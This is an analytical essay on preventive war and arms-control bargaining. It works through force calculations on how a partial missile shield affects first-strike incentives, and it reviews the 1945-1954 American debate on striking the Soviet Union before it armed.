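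Suppose instead that the other side will be able to attack from the third year on. It will stop making concessions that year, because the threat of war will be enough to prevent building. Even if it conceded all 10 in each of the first two years, the arming state would receive only 19, compared with 40 from building at once, so the arming state builds at once.

Spaniel applies this to the Soviet bomb, which Moscow first tested in 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to credibly threaten preventive war, but Stalin expected American pressure to grow. Building the bomb quickly was very expensive for a ruined country, and Spaniel estimates that about one Soviet citizen in 400 worked on the project. The timing fits his argument. But Stalin would surely have wanted a bomb even if he had expected the danger to stay the same, so the case is better evidence for why no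 deal was available than for why he wanted the weapon.

The builder of a shield could face similar pressure if its rival were tied down in another war or didn't yet have weapons that could destroy many satellites. The builder would then want most of its interceptors in orbit before the rival was ready to attack them, and wouldn't trust the rival's promise of concessions in return for a pause in deployment.

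Unlike the Soviet Union in the 1940s, this builder can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it has less to fear from delay. The threat it needs to beat is probably a limited attack on the satellites. Hurrying would also cause a fast shift in power, which is the hardest kind to compensate for, and would leave less time for testing, so both governments would be less sure of what the shield can do.

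### Bargaining over the build-up itself

Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) develops Fearon's suggestion that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength. States can bargain over weapons, troop positions and territory as well as over the issues in dispute. A state that gives up a weapon now has less power to misuse later, so the other side doesn't have to trust its promises.

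In a two-round example, two sides bargain over a stake worth 1 in each round. The second round counts nine tenths as much as the first, and a war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.2. If the rising side's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.8 between rounds, the declining side fights. Under Chadefaux's condition, it would accept a rise to just under 0.66, so the rising side can give up enough weapons to stop at 0.65. The rising side then expects about 0.77 over the two rounds, compared with 0.37 from fighting. In Chadefaux's basic model, a bargain of this kind is always available, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise be.

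Chadefaux's main example of such a bargain is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had the largest navy, the United States was building one "second to none", and Japan was expanding too. The treaty limited all three, along with France and Italy, and its parties destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's, partly to avoid a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that this kind of quiet restraint is common and that historians overlook it because nothing happens. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to test if the cases that support it are overlooked.

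He gives several reasons why such bargains can fail, and most of them apply to a shield:

- Some capabilities come in jumps. A state can't give up half of its first nuclear weapon. Interceptors are easier to divide, but their political effect may still jump when the last few surviving warheads are at stake.
- Giving up power to one country also weakens a state against others. A limit that reassured Russia might leave the United States with less protection against North Korea, or with a weaker position towards China.
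- Some sources of power are valuable in themselves. A shield threatens the rival but also protects people against an accidental launch, so giving it up has a cost beyond the loss of bargaining power.
- Leaders change, and voters or soldiers may resent concessions. A would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930, after he had signed a further naval agreement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

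A bargain over a missile shield is easier to reach than one over a nuclear weapons program because the rival has its own arsenal. A state that sees another developing a bomb usually wants it to have no nuclear weapons at all. But a rival with many survivable warheads can tolerate a small shield, so the two governments can negotiate over a range of interceptor numbers. That range narrows as the rival's second-strike force shrinks. Since nobody knows how well the interceptors work, the rival would want a low limit and the builder would say a higher one was harmless.

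The rival has options between trusting the builder and attacking it. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether the rising one is hostile. Limited containment, short of war, leaves a hostile state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. That evidence can be good enough to prevent a war even when the shift in power is large. By the same reasoning, a rival could add missiles and decoys while offering talks, and learn something from how the builder responded.

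### What inspectors learn

A limit on arms is useful only if each side can check that the other is complying. But inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and they think it is the main reason arms control is so rare.

In their model, a deal must make secret cheating unattractive. In simplified notation, it does so when

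δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of cheating produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is the gain from having the weapon rather than being caught and punished, k is the cost of one round of effort, and S is what the two sides together save by having a deal. δ is still the weight of the next round.

If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, G = 50, k = 1 and S = 10, the inspectors must detect at least 32 percent of attempts, or 88 percent if the weapon is worth twice as much. If inspection revealed nothing else of value, the arming state could always offer enough access, however tempting cheating was. But access may also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war, and above some level of access that side would rather attack than keep the deal. If this level is lower than the one needed to detect enough cheating,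 no deal is possible.

This leads Coe and Vaynman to disagree with Debs and Monteiro, who hold that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors, present permanently, could have done so. But Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was also helping his opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but they were also his homes, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal safety. Iraq obstructed inspections of such places, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

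The evidence for the trade-off is good. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with disarming him.

Their other cases suggest that governments can limit weapons they can monitor without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships because spies could see them under construction. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were. Satellites later allowed governments to count missile silos, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded.

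Verifying limits on mobile missiles required inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access and on tools such as a sensor at a factory exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

An orbital shield combines both kinds of problem. Counting interceptors is closer to counting battleships, as long as the interceptors don't look like ordinary satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. A communications satellite large enough to carry an interceptor would cause the same difficulty as the civilian aircraft factories. Checking how well the interceptors work would be much harder than counting them. The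 rival would need test data and details of how the sensors distinguish warheads from decoys, and it could use that information to build better decoys. A treaty could limit numbers, orbits and tests more easily than performance.

The builder might agree to a limit only if the rival stopped adding missiles, and would then want proof that none were hidden. Technology that helps the builder count mobile missiles may also help it find them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how small satellites, drones and artificial intelligence affect this trade-off.

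Inspecting a country without nuclear weapons may expose a base or a regime to attack, while inspecting the rival may expose the missiles whose survival prevents an attack, a risk that grows as the shield does. Agreement may also be harder for political reasons. According to an article in War on the Rocks about verifying limits on AI, some arms control agreements rest partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A government that builds a shield to escape that vulnerability may not want to accept it again in a treaty.

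## Force calculations: how the incentive to strike first changes as a defence grows

The bargaining models take the cost of a war as given, so they don't show how much it would change if the builder's defence could stop another fifty warheads. Analysts have tried to estimate this with force calculations, which simulate a nuclear war twice, once with each side striking first, and compare the results. The method is nearly as old as the long-range missile. An American paper, *Stability* (1958), used a mathematical model of surprise attack and retaliation to judge proposals for arms inspection.

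### From warheads to an index

Canavan developed a version of the calculation at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and describes it in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (2001). The attacker aims some of its warheads at the enemy's missiles and the rest at airfields, ports and other military assets. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, so a missile targeted by two warheads has a 4 percent chance of surviving. The enemy retaliates with its surviving missiles and its submarines at sea.

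The attacker divides its warheads according to how much it values damaging the enemy compared with limiting retaliation. In one of Canavan's cases, it aims 26 percent of them at the enemy's missiles. If it cares half as much about damaging the enemy, that share rises to 37 percent.

The next step turns warheads into damage. If n warheads arrive in a country with T targets, they destroy a share of 1 − e^(−n/T), so each extra warhead does less damage than the one before. A missile defence enters the calculation here, by reducing n. The cost of the war to one side is then

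[D + w(1 − E)] / (1 + w)

where D is the share of its own targets that it loses, E is the share of the enemy's targets that it destroys, and w is the weight it gives to damaging the enemy. Analysts calculate this cost for a side that strikes first and again for the same side when it is struck first. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the usual index. A ratio of 1 means that going first brings no advantage, and a ratio near 0 means that it brings a very large one.

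The formula adds a country's own losses to its failure to damage the other side, although these are different kinds of quantity. In an earlier report, *Evolution in Strategic Forces and Doctrine*, Canavan admits that the main justification is that the results don't depend too much on the weight w. He adds that nobody has suggested a better way to combine the two.

### A rival with 300 warheads

An invented case shows what a growing defence does. The rival has 300 warheads, of which 30 would survive the builder's first strike, and the defence can stop K warheads. (K is the number of warheads stopped. It may take many interceptors to stop one.)

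| Warheads the defence can stop (K) | Warheads that land if the rival strikes second | Warheads that land if the rival strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 20 | 290 |
| 25 | 5 | 275 |
| 30 | 0 | 270 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

Between K = 30 and K = 300, the rival can hurt the builder only by striking first. This is the basis of the argument that partial defences are the most dangerous kind, since a rival facing no defence can retaliate even after being struck first, and one facing a complete defence gains nothing by striking early. According to Canavan, Mikhail Gorbachev made the same point to the Americans at Reykjavik in 1986, when he said they could not build a shield against a Soviet first strike but might build one good enough to stop the weakened retaliation that followed an American one.

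In the table, the danger begins when the defence can stop a tenth of the rival's arsenal. It does not peak when the defence is half built, so the word "partial" is slightly misleading.

The index shows which side's incentives change more. Suppose each side has 100 equally valuable targets, the builder's forces destroy 90 percent of the rival's targets whoever starts the war, and w is 0.6, the value Canavan uses most often.

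| K | Rival's cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first | Builder's cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both ratios are lowest at K = 30, and the builder's recovers only when the shield is almost complete. The builder's ratio falls by four fifths to reach that low, while the rival's barely falls. The builder's forces destroy the rival in either case, so the defence barely changes what the rival suffers, but it removes nearly all the damage the builder would suffer by attacking. If a partial defence leads to war, the most likely causes are the builder's temptation to attack and the rival's fear of that temptation.

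These results assume that the defence stops a fixed number of warheads. If it instead stopped two thirds of incoming warheads, 100 would get through from a first strike and 10 from a retaliation, and the rival would never lose its second strike entirely. Real defences probably come closer to stopping a fixed number, as in the table, because they have a limited stock of interceptors. Interceptors in orbit are also more effective against ragged retaliation. Only a few are within range of a missile field at any moment, so a single large launch can overwhelm them, but if the launches are spread over several hours, new interceptors keep coming into range.

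### Do defences always make things worse?

The best-known studies come from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of the US Air Force's strategic analysis. Kent and Thaler set out their method in a volume on offensive forces, then applied it to nationwide missile defences in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990). They judged first-strike stability between the superpowers to be robust at the time, but concluded that a defence built by either side against the other's missiles would generally erode it. A smaller defence might cope with accidental or unauthorised launches and attacks by third countries without eroding stability, but the first phase of the system the United States was then planning seemed larger than that.

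How much defence is harmless depends on the rival. Stopping 25 warheads would have meant little to the Soviet Union, which had thousands. In the worked example, the same 25 interceptions cut the retaliation from 30 warheads to 5. A defence sized for a small third country can therefore be harmless to one large rival but threaten to disarm another.

O'Neill (1987), in *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. He listed the properties that any sensible index of crisis instability should have, derived an index from axioms of game theory, and applied it to a simple nuclear exchange, with and without submarines. Defences tended to harm stability unless they were very large and the side that struck first gained no advantage in attacking the other side's defences.

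The second condition is hard to meet for a defence that is in orbit or depends on a few radars. At K = 100, a rival that strikes first might use 20 warheads against radars and control centres and so cut the defence to 40. Then 240 warheads would land, compared with 200 if it had left the defence alone. If the builder struck first, the rival's 30 surviving warheads could hardly do the same. If both sides have shields, the side that strikes first can also damage the other's shield before its main attack arrives, while keeping its own intact against the retaliation.

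In *Evolution in Strategic Forces and Doctrine*, Canavan argues that the transition does not have to pass through a dangerous stage. He combines two kinds of defence. One shoots at missiles while their engines are still burning, and the other, called "preferential", protects chosen targets and ignores warheads aimed elsewhere. Either alone changes the index by 10 to 15 percent at low levels, but a suitable mixture moves it towards 1 without ever lowering it. The first layer reduces the attack, and the second then saves a good part of the retaliatory force. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Crisis stability of space-based defenses* also finds that interceptors in space can increase stability by helping land-based missiles and bombers survive a first strike.

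The disagreement is mostly about whose missiles the defence protects. Suppose the rival in the example also has a defence, which saves another 50 of its warheads from the builder's attack. Then 80 survive, and 50 still get through when K = 30. Canavan describes a transition in which defences protect both sides' retaliatory forces, but a one-sided shield over the builder's cities does not protect the rival's.

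*Interaction of strategic defenses with crisis stability*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, found that even one-sided defences had little effect on the index, though they reduced the number of weapons delivered. But the study was about superpowers with large bomber fleets, which a missile defence cannot stop. Canavan puts the number of bomber weapons after the first arms reduction treaty at about 4,500 for each side. Kent and Thaler likewise thought effective bombers on both sides would be critical to any move towards defence. A rival that relies on a few hundred missiles has no bomber fleet to fall back on.

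Canavan's report is also partly advocacy, since it argues that threatening cities is immoral and that defences should protect states as they move away from nuclear weapons. His mechanism is still sound, but it requires both governments to let each other's ability to retaliate survive while they build defences, and to get the mixture right.

### Why the strong side and the weak side would strike

In his 2001 paper, Canavan argues that a government considering an attack should compare the cost of attacking with the cost of staying at peace. He thinks the usual ratio compares the wrong things, because nobody plans to strike second. Peace has a cost in his model because a government at peace does no damage to its enemy. That cost is w/(1 + w), or 0.38 when w is 0.6.

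Attacking a peaceful enemy is worthwhile when the attacker's losses, D, are less than w times the enemy's losses, E. At w = 0.6, which Canavan calls moderately aggressive, a government would accept losing 59 of its own targets to destroy 100 equally valuable enemy targets. It is hard to think of a nuclear government that has behaved this way. Canavan similarly concludes that, since the strikes his model predicts have not occurred, real governments probably care less about damaging each other than he assumed.

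In a crisis between equals, chance decides which side gets the first opportunity to attack. Canavan gives each side 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones, then adds warheads to the vulnerable missiles. Neither side wants to strike until each vulnerable missile carries about 3.5 warheads. Beyond that point, whichever side gets the opportunity attacks, partly because it knows the other would.

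With five warheads per missile, a side's loss is 0.33 if it strikes first and 0.74 if it is struck first. With an even chance of going first, its expected loss is about 0.54, which is worse than peace, so it does better to avoid a confrontation. It would seek one only if its chance of going first were above 88 percent. Uncertainty about who will go first protects both sides, but a defence builder with good satellites and fast conventional weapons may feel confident enough of going first that this uncertainty no longer deters it.

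The results are less reassuring when the forces are unequal. In one of Canavan's cases, a strong side has about 5,000 warheads and a weak side has 300, 240 of them on submarines. With 40 percent of the submarines at sea, fewer than a hundred of the weak side's warheads would survive an attack. The strong side's loss is only about 0.1 if it strikes first, well below the 0.38 for peace, so it has an incentive to attack before the weak side's forces can grow.

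The weak side would lose about 0.9 by striking first, more than twice what it loses in peace. It still strikes if it gets the chance, because it expects the strong side to attack for gain otherwise, and being struck first would be slightly worse. Both kinds of war are much worse for the weak side than peace, so it would much rather stay out of the crisis.

The weak side can't remove the strong side's incentive to strike first by being peaceful, because the strong side's calculation doesn't depend on the weak side's w, the weight it puts on damaging its opponent. Canavan sees only one obvious remedy, which is for the strong side to care less about damaging the weak side and to make this known. At 300 warheads, the strong side's w would have to fall to about 0.11. His model contains no missile defence, but a defence that stopped some of the surviving warheads should affect the strong side much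 as a smaller enemy arsenal does.

In an earlier book on nuclear deterrence, Powell found no risk of preemption in a similar game. Canavan attributes the difference in results to the payoffs. Powell assumed that a state would rather submit than start a general nuclear war, whereas Canavan counts only damage to military targets. However, many ports and airfields are close to large cities, and a government that took civilian deaths into account would find Powell's assumption more accurate.

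### When the gap becomes a reason to strike

At K = 30 in the worked example, the rival can land 270 warheads if it strikes first and none if it strikes second. But the builder destroys the rival in both cases, so this difference alone is not a reason to strike.

The cost formula gives the point at which striking first makes sense. The rival prefers it when the chance that the builder will otherwise attack is greater than

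(D − wE₁) / (D − wE₂)

D is what the rival loses in any war, E₁ is the damage it does by striking first, and E₂ is the damage it does by retaliating. With D at 0.9 and w at 0.6, the chance must exceed 44 percent when there is no defence and 38 percent at K = 30. If the rival cares mainly about its own survival, so that w is 0.1, the thresholds are 92 and 90 percent. If w is zero, the rival never gains by striking first.

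So the gap between 270 and 0 is a reason to strike only if war seems likely, and for most plausible governments war would have to seem almost unavoidable. The calculation supports preemption in a crisis far better than preventive war in peacetime. A rival may still have a reason for preventive war if it fears what the builder will do to it in later years, but that reason comes from the bargaining models, not the table.

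The threshold would be lower if striking first reduced the rival's own losses. If a first strike cut those losses from 90 to 70 percent of the rival's targets, even a rival with no interest in damaging the builder would strike once it thought the chance of being attacked was above 78 percent. A rival with 300 warheads probably couldn't reduce its losses that much against a builder that has submarines at sea.

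The two thresholds affect each other. A builder with w at 0.1 would attack a peaceful rival only if it expected to lose fewer than nine of its hundred targets, which becomes possible at about K = 21. As the shield approaches that level, the rival has more reason to expect an attack, and the builder has more reason to worry that the rival will act on that expectation. O'Neill defines crisis instability as the danger of war that comes from each side's fear that the other is about to attack. The force calculations can measure the conditions for that fear, but not how frightened either government is.

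### Making the retaliation survive

If 150 of the rival's 300 warheads would survive a first strike, the builder must be able to stop 150 to prevent any retaliation. The dangerous range now runs from K = 150 to K = 300, instead of starting at K = 30. At K = 100, the rival can still land 50 warheads by striking second, so it has less reason to strike early and the builder has less reason to attack.

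If the rival instead doubles its arsenal to 600 but protects it no better, 60 missiles survive and the band runs from 60 to 600, so the danger starts later but lasts longer. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) reached a related conclusion about the superpowers in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. They found that the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than their number, and that cuts alone might even increase the incentive to strike first. They recommended combining cuts with better basing.

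In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States learned to protect its ability to retaliate. In his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalls that the country kept some bombers in the air at all times and gave up the Atlas and Titan missiles, because fuelling them could take longer than a Soviet missile needed to arrive. It relied instead on submarines and on quick-launching missiles in scattered silos. Robert McNamara told senators that he was pleased the Soviets were protecting their missiles too. He argued that Moscow would hardly think of attacking unless it feared an attack itself.

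This reasoning fits the numbers well, but the state building the defence may not welcome it, because every warhead the rival hides is one more that the defence must stop. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, thought that the United States could in some circumstances complete the transition without either superpower ever having a great incentive to strike first. They thought this less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides, without making their own forces safer, kept adding weapons that could destroy protected targets.

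Whether the rival can keep its surviving force larger than K depends largely on relative costs. A study Kent led, described in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American effort to limit damage by enlarging its attack, for less money than the United States spent. The US official Paul Nitze later made a similar cost comparison a condition for deploying defences. If the study's finding still holds, a rich enough rival can prevent the dangerous band from opening. A poorer one may be unable to afford the new missiles or to finish them in time.

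A cheaper remedy is for the rival to launch on warning, before the builder's warheads arrive, so that it retaliates with nearly 300 warheads instead of 30. The rival needn't be certain of launching in time. At K = 30, if the builder sees a one in ten chance that the rival will succeed, it must expect an average of 27 warheads to land. The Los Alamos study of strategic defences found that launch on warning would make little difference, but the forces in that study could retaliate from submarines and aircraft anyway. Launch on warning could close most of the gap for a rival whose missiles sit in known silos. However, its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, at a time when the shield has already made them nervous.

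### Doubt and political purpose

The tables treat K as a known number. Suppose instead that the true number could be up to 20 higher or lower than the best estimate. A cautious rival would worry that the defence could stop all 30 of its retaliating warheads once the estimate reached 10, because the true number might be 30. A cautious builder could not count on stopping them all until the estimate reached 50. At estimates between 10 and 50, the rival therefore fears losing its ability to retaliate, although the builder is not confident that its defence would prevent retaliation.

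Supporters of missile defence have presented this kind of doubt as a benefit. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued in the 1980s that military planners tend to overestimate an opponent's forces, so Soviet leaders facing an American shield would be careful in a crisis. This is reasonable for a Soviet first strike, but the same habit would make them overestimate how much of their retaliation the shield could stop, and so give them more reason to expect an American attack.

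Political purpose is a larger omission. The models start with two sides that may attack each other but don't explain why either would want to. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) thinks this reflects how the early nuclear strategists misread history. Schelling and his colleagues worried about surprise attacks, accidents and arms races because they believed these had caused earlier wars, but Gavin finds little evidence that they had.

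Pearl Harbor is Gavin's clearest example. The attack surprised the Americans tactically, but Washington had demanded that Japan give up its holdings in China, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. Gavin also cites a large study of the nuclear competition, based on classified documents, which largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for what each superpower deployed.

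He still calls strategic stability an illuminating way to look at weapons, and finds its central idea, that neither side should be able to disarm the other, easy to understand. But he doubts whether it should be the main goal of policy. Governments also want to use nuclear threats. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy to plan for a limited use of nuclear weapons to raise the risk for Moscow. At about the same time, he was co-writing a book on arms control that urged the superpowers to reduce such risks.

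A country may want a shield without wishing to attack, because being less exposed to retaliation makes its threats on behalf of allies more believable. Whatever the builder intends, its rival sees the same decline in its own ability to retaliate. The danger then arises in a dispute over an ally or a territory, when the builder presses harder than it would have dared to before and the rival has to judge whether an attack is coming.

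Gavin's criticism applies less well to the middle of a defensive transition than to the Cold War. For most of the Cold War, both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, so politics could decide the outcome. An ordinary political quarrel becomes much more dangerous if one side's shield can stop all the weapons its rival would have left after a first strike.

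## The American debate on preventive war, 1945 to 1954

For about ten years after 1945, the United States could bomb Soviet cities with atomic weapons, while the Soviet Union could do little damage to American ones. Officials in Washington knew this advantage would not last, because the Soviet Union would eventually have many bombs and the aircraft to carry them. Some of them argued for going to war before then. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower never started such a war, and their governments' records explain much of why.

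### A lead that could not win a war

The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, ended the American monopoly but not the American lead:

| Year | US nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons | US forecast of the Soviet total, made in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 25–45 |
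| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 200 |

The US government later declassified the American totals, and the Soviet totals are outside estimates that were also made later. The forecasts are for the middle of each year.

The early American force was weaker than the figures suggest. In 1947 the bombs were stored in pieces, and about forty men needed two days to assemble one. The Soviet arsenal grew slowly at first. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, dates the plutonium for the second and third Soviet bombs to November and December 1949. In mid-1950, Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights.

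American planners still did not expect to win quickly. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of war plans in which they treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of the conventional bombs dropped on Germany and Japan. Aircraft flying from Britain, Egypt and India would attack Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for a long war that might end in an invasion.

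In 1948 the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee under General Hubert Harmon what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. The committee reported in May 1949 that attacking seventy cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might unite the population behind the government. It expected about 2.7 million deaths. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany without surrendering.

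The Air Force could also find support in the report, because the committee thought only atomic bombing could do serious damage quickly. That was a good reason to use the bombs early if war came, though not to start a war.

The Joint Chiefs wrote the committee's conclusion into their next war plan, Offtackle, in December 1949. They assumed that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe whatever the bombers did. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. According to Holloway, the surviving Soviet evidence suggests that Moscow expected much the same war.

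The Soviet Union had hardly any nuclear weapons, but the United States still lacked a disarming capability because the Soviet army could respond to an American attack by occupying Western Europe. This threat of punishment was much like a second-strike force's threat to destroy cities.

### The argument for striking first

Advocates of preventive war based their case on the belief that no defence could stop an atomic attack by bombers. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote early in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became dangerous. A year later General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise attack.

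At the end of 1947, a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". The board, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted American forces to be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked. They did not argue against the proposal but told him the decision was political. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, wrote in a covering letter that Congress would have to redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

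General Orvil Anderson, who wrote much of the official survey of the bombing of Japan, used it to redefine aggression. He argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force intended for America's destruction. On this view, destroying that force before the enemy could use it was self-defence. By the same standard, a rival today could call the construction of a missile shield an act of war.

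Gentile goes a little too far in treating all of this as preventive thinking. In a paper of February 1947, for example, the Joint Chiefs discussed how to recognise that a war was "practically at hand", which is closer to preemption. Compton's board could have meant either prevention or preemption. But Admiral Ralph Ofstie did urge a preventive war, fought largely with nuclear weapons, in a classified memorandum in 1948. Many officers also assumed that the Soviet Union would reason as they did and attack American cities without warning as soon as it could, which made waiting look still more dangerous.

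Outside the government, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world authority to control all atomic weapons. He thought the West should give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to agree or face war, rather than attack without warning. If the Soviet Union had accepted, the West would have prevented the shift in power without a war. But in a letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that the Russians would probably not yield without a war, that the war might ruin Western Europe, and that it would still be worth fighting.

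That November, newspapers reported that he had told a London audience that the West had to choose between war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission. Russell protested that he had not urged an immediate war. While campaigning against nuclear weapons in the 1950s, he denied ever having supported preventive war, then conceded in a 1959 BBC interview that he had. Scholars still argue over whether he wanted a war or only a convincing threat, though the letter suggests that he was at least prepared for the threat to fail.

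The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser on nuclear weapons, was more direct, if the best-known evidence is reliable. Life magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as asking why, if people wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, they should not do it today. The quotation appeared only after his death, so it is weak evidence of his exact words. His letters do show that he considered total war with the Soviet Union very likely, and someone who is sure a war is coming has a reason to prefer that it come early.

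Few Americans advocated preventive war, perhaps because anyone who doubted that war with the Soviet Union was coming had much less reason to start one. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, recalled that preventive war was a live issue before 1950 for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

### NSC 68 and the date of 1954

The Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Truman asked for a study of what it meant, and in April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, delivered the National Security Council report *NSC 68*. The group warned that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years, and considered four responses: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength.

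NSC 68 rejected preventive war but stated the case for it fairly. Supporters of such a war said that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the West and held back from open fighting only because that suited it. Some also said that free countries would never mobilise properly without a war, which NSC 68 called a powerful argument in the light of history.

NSC 68's military objection to preventive war drew on the Harmon study. NSC 68 argued that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that they could still use their army to dominate most of Eurasia. The resulting long war, it warned, would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, which were much of what the United States was trying to protect.

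They also objected on moral and political grounds. They thought Americans would probably support the war once it had begun, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the United States had really tried to reach a peaceful settlement. Those doubts would make it hard for the United States to build a satisfactory international order, even after a victory.

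The paper concluded that these considerations ruled out an American attack unless it responded to a Soviet attack that was on its way or imminent. It defined "preventive" war broadly, as any attack not provoked by an enemy attack, but made an exception for what this report calls preemption. It called for the United States to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack landed.

The discussion of isolation comes closer to the logic of two windows. The drafters thought that if the United States withdrew from the world and watched Soviet power grow, many Americans might eventually favour a desperate surprise attack to restore the balance. But they thought the Soviet Union would probably attack first. Even if the American attack succeeded, the United States would face "appalling tasks" in a world that the Soviet Union had occupied and the war had wrecked.

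The group recommended that the West build up its other forces while American atomic superiority still discouraged Soviet aggression. They expected a dangerous situation in 1954 if programmes stayed as they were, and they wanted to postpone it. They accepted that rearming might itself provoke a war, but argued that this risk would grow the longer the West delayed.

### The speech and the interview

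North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the argument for preventive war became public that summer. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Matthews stayed in office until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

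A few days later Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, told an Alabama newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. General Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Air Force, suspended him. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman said that Americans did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators.

Anderson had lectured along these lines at the college for years. According to Gentile, Anderson lost his post for publicly challenging official policy and frightening people. Brodie wrote to him the next day that the affair had brought his view to the nation's attention more forcefully than anything else could have.

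The press had already taken up the question. Time's *Background For War* weighed war now, war later and no war at all, and warned that putting off preparations beyond a 1953 deadline meant "waiting for the atomic dust to settle on Chicago". In 1950, advocates of preventive war included the civilian head of the navy and the head of the Air Force's senior college. A much later essay, History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War*, says others dismissed the Cold War's advocates of preventive war as "loonies", which may be true of later decades.

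### Cautious while weak, bolder when strong

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks this argument influenced American policy much more than most earlier writers did. An H-Diplo roundtable of historians describes his view that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have believed, and that governments watch the military balance closely when they make foreign policy.

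In *A "Wasting Asset"*, which covers 1949 to 1954, Trachtenberg argues that this concern explains a change in American behaviour. The title refers to the atomic lead, which was expected to lose value with time. He finds that leaders felt too weak for a showdown in 1950 and 1951, so they avoided one and rearmed. They grew more willing to escalate as the new forces became available.

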